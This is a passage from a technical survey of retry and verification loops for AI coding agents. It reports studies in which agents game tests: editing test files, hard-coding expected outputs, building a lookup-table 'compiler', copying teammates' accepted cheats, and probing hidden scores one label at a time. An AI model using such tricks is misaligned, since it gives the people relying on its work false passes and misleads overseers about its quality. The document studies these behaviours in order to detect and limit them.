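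*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows how voting can make results worse when that condition fails. Suppose a model used as a judge has a 75 percent chance of accepting 30 percent of wrong answers on each call and always rejects the rest. One call accepts 22.5 percent of wrong answers, a majority of three accepts 25.3 percent, and a majority of many calls accepts close to 30 percent. If correct answers pass each call 90 percent of the time, a majority of three accepts 97.2 percent of them. False accepts grow by a larger factor than true accepts, so precision falls.

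A loop that already holds an answer can also require a clear margin before replacing it. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the verifier checks the old and new candidates eight times each, and the new one replaces the old only if it gets at least five more acceptances. For the four verifier models tested, including one that could barely tell valid candidates from invalid ones, the calculated chance of replacing a valid candidate with an invalid one was at most 0.6 percent in a single round and below 3 percent over five rounds. These figures assume that repeated checks are independent, which is false if the verifier tends to make the same mistake on each check.

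Even rare test glitches matter when a loop allows many retries. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that 1,000 re-runs have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a test that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. If a test suite wrongly passes answers at that rate, and the model solves a very hard task once in 100,000 attempts, about 10 of every 11 passes would be false. Re-running the suite 1,000 times beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem.

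Letting the agent write its own tests may make the test results noisier. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged tests written by coding agents as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as tests written by people. The agents used random values and the file system more, while people relied slightly more on waiting for other processes. The scan only detects suspicious patterns, so the flagged tests are not confirmed flakes. Reading the test code is a poor way to confirm them, since *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* found that code-based detectors did no better than always guessing the more common label once the researchers removed shortcuts in the benchmarks. Running the same code several times is still the most direct check.

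### What attempt counts reveal

A final report of "tests passed" looks the same after one attempt as after forty. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the retry budget an unreported confounder, because two teams with the same worker and the same check would issue identical certificates for work of different quality if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. Their tool logs the verdict and the check's output for every attempt.

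Their tool also writes a line to the log when the budget runs out, before the worker starts again, so counting lines would give eleven attempts when the limit is ten. Each line therefore records whether the worker ran. In one of their loops, a faulty setting made the agent exit without doing anything, and the log showed four failed attempts at a task the agent had never tried.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a verdict never change once issued. A failed program goes back for correction and returns as a new candidate with a new identity, and each verdict records the version of the program, the version of the verifier and the environment in which it ran. Two different verdicts on the same program in the same environment then expose a flaky check, which would go unnoticed if the second run overwrote the first.

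A team can also use attempt counts to measure precision at each attempt, which is the main input to the stopping rule. It can group accepted answers by attempt number, have a person check a sample from each group, and set the retry budget where precision drops below C/(B + C). With 50 answers per group, a measured precision of 58 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, small enough to distinguish the first attempt from the third in the Llama example but not the third from the fourth.

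The pass rate at each attempt number is informative even if nobody checks the answers. With blind retries and an unchanging verifier, the pass rate among tasks still running can only stay level or fall, because the tasks most likely to pass leave first. In the Llama example, it falls from 67 percent on the first attempt to 44, 36 and 35 percent on the next three. If the rate rises in a large log, the retries are not blind or the verifier has changed. The agent may be learning to do the task or learning to pass the tests, and the pass rate alone is not enough to tell which.

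## What changes when the model sees why it failed?

When a loop passes an error message back to the model, the new prompt changes the distribution of the next attempt. Attempts that satisfy the verifier become more likely, including wrong ones. The loop may therefore pass more often because the model is finding its bugs or because it is fitting its code to the tests.

### How an error message changes the next attempt

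Consider again a median function that sorts a list and takes the middle element, without averaging the middle pair when the length is even. A test runs it on 1, 2, 3, 4, and the message comes back "expected 2.5, got 3". At least three edits would make this test pass:

- averaging the middle pair, which is correct
- subtracting a half whenever the length is even, which gives 2.5 here but 9.5 instead of 6 for the list 1, 2, 10, 20
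- returning 2.5 whenever the list is exactly 1, 2, 3, 4

A model that cannot read the tests would almost never subtract a half or hard-code 2.5 on a blind attempt, because those numbers don't appear in the task. The failure message contains them, so it makes those edits more likely, but it also makes the correct edit more likely by pointing to the real bug. If the model can read the test files, as many coding agents can, it has the numbers from the start, and the message mainly shows which case to work on.

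Write h for the history, meaning everything in the prompt about earlier failures. Let g(h) be the chance that the next attempt is correct and accepted, and w(h) the chance that it is wrong and accepted. If the next attempt passes, it is correct with probability

g(h) / (g(h) + w(h)).

In a blind loop, g and w are the same on every attempt at a task, so precision stays constant. In an informed loop, each failure changes both, and precision rises or falls depending on which grows faster.

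Suppose a model's blind attempts at a hard task are genuine 0.1 percent of the time and game the tests 0.1 percent of the time. After the first failure, error messages double the genuine rate to 0.2 percent and raise the gaming rate to 2 percent. With a budget of 100 attempts on each of 1,000 such tasks, the loops return roughly the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Blind retries | Informed retries |
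|---|---|---|
| Answers returned | 180 | 890 |
| Genuine | 90 | 80 |
| Gaming | 90 | 810 |

The messages double the chance of a genuine answer on each attempt, but the loop returns fewer genuine answers because a gamed pass usually ends it first. If the messages had instead raised the genuine rate tenfold and only doubled the gaming rate, about five in six of the later passes would be genuine.

The history usually also contains the model's last program, and the next attempt is often an edit of it. If that program follows a bad plan, informed retries can keep patching it, whereas a blind retry might have started over.

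### When a repair loop helps and when it harms

A loop that repairs its current answer can also break a correct one. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models this with four rates. The catch rate c is the chance that the check flags a wrong answer, and the fix rate r is the chance that the model then repairs it. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that the check flags a correct answer, and the breakage rate b is the chance that the resulting "correction" damages it. If the first answer is correct with probability p, the answer after the loop is correct with probability

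p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term counts correct answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that the loop repairs. The loop helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb.

In terms of the verifier's error rates, c is 1 − α and f is 1 − β.

Dastidar measured the rates on 400 spreadsheet tasks, using an AI business analyst made by his company, Leni. Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, and the LibreOffice spreadsheet program recalculated its formulas. A small, specially trained model then compared the results with the instructions. If it found a discrepancy, Claude tried to correct it, for at most two rounds. The recalculation matters because the tool Claude used to write formulas does not compute them, so Claude could not see a wrong result when it wrote the cell.

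The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the workbooks were wrong. The checker flagged 8 of the 40 (c = 20 percent), and Claude repaired 6 of those 8 (r = 75 percent). The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, so f was zero and the loop could not do harm. With no false alarms to observe, b remains unknown. The formula gives a gain of 10 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points, which matches the six rescued tasks.

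This was a small part of the product's advantage. The product scored 91.25 percent, 11 points above the published score for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and 9.5 of those points came from better prompts and supporting software. The checker also accepted 80 percent of wrong answers, but it was useful because the few answers it flagged really were wrong.

A checker that raises false alarms can do more harm as the generator gets better, because there are more correct answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. The table uses the measured c and r but assumes, for illustration, that the checker flags 10 percent of correct answers and that a fifth of those false alarms result in a correct answer being broken.

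| First answer correct | Points gained by repairs | Points lost to breakage | Correct after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 56.5% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 81.4% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 89.7% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 2.0 | 97.2% |

The break-even point is 88 percent. A team that installs a repair loop around one model and later switches to a better one should measure the false-alarm rate again.

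Small gains per step could matter more on long tasks. If a task needs all ten of its steps to succeed and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 35 percent of the time. Raising each step to 91.5 percent lifts that to 41 percent. Dastidar predicts this effect but has not confirmed it. On GAIA, a set of questions that need long chains of tool use, the loop added only about 1 point over an estimated baseline.

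The choice of checker may also matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked its own workbooks in place of the small model, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar attributes the drop to the loss of an independent, specialised observer. However, he ran each configuration only once and did not try a large model from another developer, which would have shown whether independence or special training made the difference.

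### More submissions, and a way out

The repair model has no term for gaming, since it counts an answer as fixed only if it is correct. Zhong and colleagues measured gains from both repair and gaming by comparing agents that could submit once with agents that could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Averaged over their models, extra submissions with this feedback raised the pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and from 33 to 38 percent on versions with contradictory tests, which can be passed only by cheating.

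Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of a team's tasks have contradictory tests. If one in ten does, then over 1,000 tasks the extra submissions add about 27 passes on the sound tasks and 5 gamed passes on the contradictory ones. That is worthwhile unless a false pass does more than five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The 27 may include some gaming too, since some passes on the ordinary tasks in the experiment involved cheating. The experiment also can't separate the effect of more information from that of more tries, because agents with more submissions had both.

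In the main experiments, the agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, so a model that declined to cheat kept receiving failure reports it could not honestly resolve. Zhong and colleagues also tried telling the models to submit a set phrase asking for a human if they found an error in the task, which would end the run immediately. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small drop in performance on the ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, and the experiment does not show why.

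Letting the model report broken tests gives the loop another possible result. Without that option, every run on a flawed task ends in a false pass or an exhausted budget, and the user can't tell from either that the tests are broken.

### Does gaming grow with the number of steps?

Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, published with SpecBench, also tracked results over 100 steps as agents sped up routines for graphics processors. After 10 steps, 26.4 percent of its 43 tasks had a faster routine that did not speed up the training of a whole model. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8 percent.

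A task is counted only once the agent has made the routine faster, so some of the increase may come from tasks on which the agent had achieved nothing after ten steps. The rise therefore does not show that the agents abandoned honest work for tricks.

The same study tested whether a model could correct itself by reviewing its own history for signs of gaming. Reviewing after a random 15 percent of steps reduced the gaming rate on the graphics routines from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but reviewing after 10 or 20 percent did not reduce it, so the effect at 15 percent could be noise. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score lowered the rate to 59.1 percent on the routines but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a set of algorithm problems.

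The results are less uniform in SpecBench, which covers larger programs. Zhao and colleagues measured the held-out gap at every step, and the average gap for the middle half of runs never closed. For Codex and Claude Code, this average began small and grew in later steps. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had the largest gap for most of the run. The gap at the 90th percentile stayed high and often widened. The typical gap grew during long runs with the Ralph pattern but stayed fairly flat with the autoresearch pattern.

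Gaming can also fall over many rounds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly rewrites an agent's own software and selects versions by a numerical grade. The researchers kept this grade separate from the signal that the agent optimises during a task. The rate of reward hacking declined across successive versions on graphics routines, which were not among the selection tasks. The experiment does not show which rewrites caused the decline, or whether separating the grade from the signal was responsible.

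### Scoring against the same test set again and again

A numerical score gives the model feedback even without an error message. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents small machine-learning problems and told them to get the best score they could on a public test set. In each run the agent edited its program, scored it, logged the result and tried again until its time ran out. The researchers planted an optional shortcut in each problem that raised the public score but was useless on a held-out set the agents never saw.

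In no-signal classification, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can average better than 50 percent. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many programs and keeping the best. The smallest version of the problem has 20 public test rows, and the best of 100 random sets of guesses would score about 77 percent on them. On the largest version, which has 20,000 rows, the best of 100 would score only about 51 percent. True accuracy is 50 percent in both cases, so the public score mostly reflects how many times the agent has tried and how small the test set is.

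The other two problems have a real pattern to learn. In one, the same people or devices appear in the training and test data, so the agent can look up part of the answer. In the other, each test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. Two language models judged whether each final program relied on a shortcut, and on average they flagged 57.1 percent of the programs.

| Problem | Runs judged to be reward hacking |
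|---|---|
| Shared people or devices | 82.5% |
| Near-copies in the training data | 72.5% |
| Labels with no pattern | 16.3% |

A prompt that warned against such shortcuts reduced the rate from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose. Requiring the agent to write down whether each experiment was valid made little difference (56.3 percent with it, 55.6 percent without). In most of the hacked runs, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the method in its own text, so lack of awareness does not explain the shortcuts.

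The 57.1 percent measures how readily agents take an available shortcut. It does not show how much the feedback contributed, because an agent can find the shared identifiers or near-copies by reading the data before it has scored anything, and no group of agents worked without repeated scoring. The same team also ran autoresearch on its original task, training a small language model, with five agents. The team saw no cheating, even after telling the agents that they needed strong results for a funding demonstration, and credits autoresearch's clearer instructions and its requirement to log every experiment.

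### Other agents' results are feedback too

Agents that share a codebase or a log also learn about other agents' attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on ImpossibleBench problems, in which one visible test is wrong. Vaid told the agents not to special-case the tests, and to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, each agent could read a file of its teammates' code, usually labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not.

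In live teams, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted records and changed one detail at a time, so that he could attribute differences to the record. These results, from several experiments, are all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
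| An empty record and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Honest code from six teammates, all of which failed | 14% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

Vaid considers whether an accepted label acts as permission or the cheat simply demonstrates a method that works. The table supports both explanations. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6 to 44 percent without describing a method, and a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had been rejected. Cheating also rose to 14 percent, against zero in that experiment's comparison group, after agents saw honest failures, which offered neither permission nor a working method. An ordinary informed loop gives the model the same kind of evidence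 as those honest failures when its own correct code fails a faulty test.

Most agents still cheated when Vaid presented the accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's (72 of 84, compared with all 84). An informed loop that carries an accepted shortcut from one task into the next could therefore encourage another shortcut. In one experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing the model's memory between tasks may therefore limit the carry-over, although the experiment did not leave the first problem's code in place, whereas a Ralph loop would.

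In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, without any label marking the cheats as accepted. Warnings from honest agents held it at 12 percent. But warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been labelled as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had that label, compared with 20 percent if it had no label. Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before that decision.

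The effect appeared in every OpenAI model he tested but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. As with ImpossibleBench, an honest answer could not pass, so the 94 percent comes from teams working with a broken test. On a sound task, a teammate's accepted code might just as easily spread a correct solution.

### Telling debugging from fitting the tests

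A developer can tell real debugging from fitting the visible tests by running hidden tests after every attempt, without showing the agent the results. Suppose the visible pass rate climbs from 60 to 95 percent over ten attempts. If the hidden pass rate climbs from 55 to 88 percent, most of the improvement is real debugging. If it only reaches 57 percent, the agent has mostly been fitting the visible tests. The final gap between the two rates can mislead on its own, because it may have existed on the first attempt, before the agent received any feedback.

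Hidden tests cannot show why a program fails them, so they do not separate honest mistakes from deliberate gaming. EvilGenie (Gabor et al.) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting obvious cases of gaming, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests estimate how much of a gain carries over to unseen tests, while a judge helps identify how the agent obtained it.

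To measure what the error messages contribute, an experiment would have to give blind and informed loops the same generator, tasks and budget, and score both with hidden tests. A third group, told only "failed", would help separate the effect of knowing about a failure from the effect of seeing the expected output. Dastidar lists comparing his loop with repeated sampling at equal cost as future work. Without that comparison, a higher pass rate after ten informed attempts may come as much from having ten attempts as from the messages.

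## Is stopping at the first pass safer than keeping the best attempt?

Stopping at the first pass can be safer because the loop returns an answer as soon as one meets the threshold, so it seldom reaches the rare attempt that scores even higher by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. Best-of-N generates all N attempts and returns the one with the highest score, so it is more likely to return such an attempt. This argument holds when scores are graded and the threshold is low. It weakens as the threshold rises, and it does not apply to a plain pass/fail test suite, where the two rules return the same answers.

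### Pass/fail tests

Suppose a loop makes N blind attempts, runs them all through a pass/fail suite and returns one of the passing attempts at random. Every passing attempt, including the first, is an independent draw from the prior with the failures removed, so it is a particular passing answer y with probability p(y)/Z, where Z is the probability that an attempt passes. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking therefore has the same mix of genuine and false passes as the first-pass rule, but it makes more attempts. If 10 percent of attempts pass and the budget is 100, the first-pass rule makes about 10 attempts on average and Best-of-N makes 100.

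The two rules can differ if a team breaks ties some other way, such as by taking the shortest program or asking a second model which is best, because that adds a graded score. They can also differ when retries use information from earlier attempts, because an agent that keeps working after a pass can build on the answer that passed.

### Distance from the prior

One way to compare the rules on graded scores is to measure how far each moves from the prior. If a rule returns answer y with probability q(y), its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior is

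Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / p(y)).

A rule's divergence from the model is the average logarithm of the factor by which it raises the probability of the answers it returns. The first-pass rule raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the probability that a single attempt passes. Its divergence is therefore ln(1/Z) when it returns an answer.

Researchers commonly used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N for the divergence of Best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N is, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. This example is a pass/fail verifier with Z = 50 percent, for which the first-pass rule's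 divergence, ln(1/Z), is also ln 2.

Either rule can move further, depending on the bar and the budget:

| | First pass | Best-of-N (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of attempts pass, N = 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% of attempts pass, N = 10 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

The first-pass rule moves as far from the prior as Best-of-N can when N is about 2.7/Z, where Z is the fraction of attempts that pass. If 1 percent of attempts pass, N is about 271.

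For rare bad answers, the largest factor matters more than the average one. Let e again be the prior probability of a class of bad answers. Best-of-N can return one only if it appears among the N attempts, so the chance is at most N · e, and close to that if bad answers always score highest. Under the first-pass rule, the chance is at most e times the mean number of attempts. If e is one in a million and the budget is 1,000 attempts, the upper bound for Best-of-N is 1 in 1,000. For the first-pass rule, it is 1 in 100,000 if 10 percent of attempts pass, but about 1 in 1,600 if only 0.1 percent do.

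### Where to set the bar

Suppose attempts at a task fall into four groups. Poor answers make up 78.9 percent and score 40, adequate ones make up 20 percent and score 70, and excellent ones make up 1 percent and score 90. The remaining 0.1 percent are exploits, which are worthless but score 100. The table shows what each rule returns, with no cap on the number of attempts under the first-pass rule.

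| Rule | Mean attempts | Poor | Adequate | Excellent | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer scoring at least 70 | 4.7 | 0% | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 9.3% | 80.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0% | 33.1% | 57.4% | 9.5% |
| First answer scoring at least 90 | 91 | 0% | 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| First answer scoring 100 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

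With a passing threshold of 70, the first-pass rule rarely returns an exploit, but it also rarely returns an excellent answer. With a threshold of 90, it returns exploits about as often as Best-of-100 does, because a high threshold is as selective as a long search. If only exploits can reach the threshold, every passing answer is an exploit, and stopping at the first pass is worse than any search.

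Every increase in N makes Best-of-N return more exploits, whereas the mix of genuine answers and exploits from the first-pass rule depends only on the passing threshold. A team that doubles its compute budget therefore unintentionally makes Best-of-N more selective.

That protection disappears if the cost of compute determines the stopping threshold, as in the Pandora's box rule of Kalayci and colleagues, which stops when another attempt would gain less than it costs. Suppose scores are percentiles, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the best score so far is u, one more attempt gains (1 − u)²/2 on average. At a cost of 0.00005 per attempt, the loop continues until an attempt scores in the top 1 percent. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, it continues until one scores in the top 0.1 percent.

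Their rule saves compute, but because it reaches the same scores as Best-of-N, it probably selects about as strongly for answers that exploit the scorer's flaws. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) adjusts the threshold to the speed of the server. The method draws a batch of answers and, if the batch was slow to arrive, requires a lower score to skip a second batch. This resembles Simon's chooser, whose aspirations fall when good options are hard to find.

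### What happens when the score is learned

The exploits in the table always score highest, which is the worst case. Most experiments on how closely real scores resemble this case use a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used the trained models to pick answers and scored the picks with the true judge.

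As N grew, the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the curve for Best-of-N was

true score = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at N = 60,000. More training data generally raised the true score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

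Gao and colleagues also optimised against the same reward models with reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than Best-of-N to reach the same rise and fall, so they warn against using divergence to compare different methods. The warning also applies to comparing ln(1/Z) with the Best-of-N formula. A proof found by a search that succeeds once in a million attempts is still valid, even though the search has a divergence of 13.8.

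Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken the fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They prove that, as N grows, the true score rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. A team can therefore search for the best N efficiently if it has a sample of true scores.

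The fall can be steep. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also tried penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then used the size of its error on a new answer as the penalty.

| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
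|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the most typical-looking answer was correct more often than the one selected using the reward model and penalty together. A long search with a poor scorer can give worse answers than ignoring the scorer.

The length of search a scorer can support depends on how much data it was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to N = 8,192. The highest true score reached with each model rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. Under that theory, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data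 raises the limit on the gain by less than 40 percent.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far Best-of-N falls short of a good answer and traces the problem to its single setting, N. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The other part grows as √(N · ε²), where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by up to N, so it can multiply that average by up to N too. The same reasoning gives √(ε²/Z) for the first-pass rule.

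One alternative to Best-of-N accepts each attempt with a probability that rises with its score above a cutoff, and returns the first one accepted. This is a first-pass rule with a verifier that accepts some answers only some of the time. A separate setting controls how strict the selection is, so allowing more attempts makes the loop more likely to accept an answer without making it more selective. On GSM8K, accuracy held up as the number of attempts allowed (N) grew, while Best-of-N's fell. But the best setting depends on the scorer's error, which users rarely know.

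### Three ways to search on SpecBench

Coding agents usually have a graded score too, the share of visible tests that pass. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies on SpecBench. The Ralph pattern returns the last version of a program, autoresearch returns the best-scoring one, and their tree search uses AIDE, a tool that drafts several programs, then repeatedly picks the most promising one to debug or improve.

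Claude Code's gap varied little by strategy, from 43 to 48 points. With Codex, tree search produced the highest hidden score and autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, tree search produced the largest gap, and the other two strategies produced higher hidden scores. Keeping the best visible score can preserve either a real improvement or a program that merely fits the tests, and these results don't show a consistent winner. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search strategy matters less than the model's ability.

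None of the three is a strict first-pass rule, because each works through a budget of steps before returning a program. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code grew late in the search, so stopping each run at its first full visible pass might help, but it would also lose any real improvements from later steps.

### The compiler that the search threw away

The lookup-table "compiler" described earlier, which stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, came from a tree search with Codex. The agent had already written a real 7,900-line compiler in the same run.

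| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. Any rule that keeps the best visible score would have selected it over the other program.

Whether a strict first-pass rule would have done better depends on its pass mark. With a mark of 50 percent, the loop would have stopped at the genuine compiler, unless an earlier version had already reached the mark. With a mark of 90 percent, it would have rejected the genuine compiler and could have returned the lookup table. If every test had to pass, it would have rejected both and continued until another version passed or the budget ran out.

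Reporting that nothing passed would have been more useful than returning the lookup table. But a longer search might also have found a lookup table that passed every test. The only pass mark that reliably prevents the loop from returning a lookup table is one low enough to accept a half-working compiler, and few users would set it that low in advance.

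## How much do hidden tests, mutation testing and property-based checks help?

A verifier is stronger when it accepts fewer of the mistakes its own generator makes. On a hard task where 13 percent of attempts are correct and the tests accept all of those, precision is 37 percent if the tests also accept 25 percent of the wrong attempts, meaning that 37 percent of passing answers are correct. If the tests accept only 5 percent of the wrong attempts, precision rises to 75 percent. On the list of tasks with evenly spread difficulty, where a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the same change raises the number of worthwhile attempts from 3 to 19.

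The false-accept rate α has to be measured on wrong answers from the model that runs in the loop. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites Ken Tsui's test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors in text that came from outside. Han also cites evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A test suite that catches 95 percent of a standard collection of bugs may therefore do much worse inside a loop.

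### Hiding or locking the tests

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues compared full, read-only and no access to the tests on repository tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero, since an agent that can't see them has little to game. Most of the few remaining passes came from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests often settle details that a bug report leaves open.

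Making the tests read-only was a compromise that restored the honest scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the test files. As the mix of tricks suggested, it helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not prevent tricks that leave those files unchanged.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that editing the tests was still the most common trick in its ImpossibleBench runs. When agents had a memory of earlier tasks, the share of all runs in which they edited the tests rose from 18 to 36 percent. In a related experiment, a correct test exposed a fault in the code. When agents altered such tests, 79 percent of the altered tests made the same call as before but expected the faulty result. Changing the expected result had been the right repair in the earlier tasks, where the tests were out of date. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights,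 and 30 of 33 altered tests asserted that an unknown user may delete things. A guard that counts tests or assertions would miss these edits because they remove neither. Restoring the original test files before every run would undo them.

Hidden tests also need protection from the rest of the system. *CoHARL* (2026) describes a system in which the component that rewrites the software around an agent could have inserted the hidden tests into the agent's prompt. In one search, the system's gate rejected all six proposed rewrites because each was an attempt to restore access to the tests. Six proposals from one search are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

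### Adding more visible tests

If agents build features that work only in isolation, one remedy is to show them tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this on SpecBench. They kept the hidden tests fixed and expanded the visible suite in two steps, first adding tests of several features at once and then adding combinations about as hard as the hidden ones.

The held-out gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, barely moved on several other tasks, and widened by 25 points on the C compiler. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when an agent could already build the combination but had no signal to do so. They think the gap widened on the compiler because the larger suite made conflicting demands on tightly connected code.

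A narrower gap between the visible and hidden scores does not always mean a better program, because adding hard tests can lower the visible score without raising the hidden one. The compiler result is easier to interpret. Visible scores on SpecBench were already close to the maximum, so the 25-point increase in the gap almost certainly means that adding tests lowered the hidden score and made the program worse.

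### Why the final check must sit outside the loop

A hidden test suite measures precision only if its results don't affect which answers the loop returns. Suppose a loop finds an answer that passes the visible tests, runs the hidden suite on it, and starts again if it fails. The hidden suite is now part of the verifier. Every returned answer has passed it, so its pass rate on those answers is 100 percent no matter how many are wrong.

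With hidden tests, as with any other check, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer grows with the number of attempts. If the hidden suite accepts 5 percent of the wrong answers that reach it, a model that can't do the task has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of twenty answers through.

That happens even with blind retries. If the agent sees the verdicts, it also learns something about the hidden tests from each one. Suppose the task is to label 100 items yes or no, and the hidden check reports how many labels are right. An agent can submit a full set of guesses, then change one label at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After at most 101 submissions it knows every answer without having learned to label anything. If the check reported only whether all 100 labels were right, the agent would learn almost nothing from each failure. A team that must use hidden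 tests as a gate should therefore report only pass or fail, not a score.

Using hidden tests as a gate can still be worthwhile because it lowers α, but the team then needs another check that runs once, at the end. If that check fails, the job should end as a failure or go to a person, because sending it back to the model would turn the check into another gate.

Test scores can leak to an agent even when they are logged only for monitoring. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems from data. Its developers told it not to use the test scores when choosing a model, but they logged those scores to follow its progress. They acknowledge that the scores may have influenced its reasoning anyway, and they did not measure the effect.

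In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), gaming fell over successive rewrites of an agent. The agent saw only public scores, while the loop that rewrote it used private scores to choose among the rewrites. The table gives the gaming rates on GPU routines, which neither the agent's own loop nor the rewriting loop had used.

| Version of the agent | Share of 38 cases gamed |
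|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent built by the company's engineers | 39% |

The fall from 55 to 32 percent means a drop from 21 cases to 12, about twice the standard error if the cases are independent. They probably aren't, since the same routine can appear in several cases. The final version and the engineers' agent differ by only three cases.

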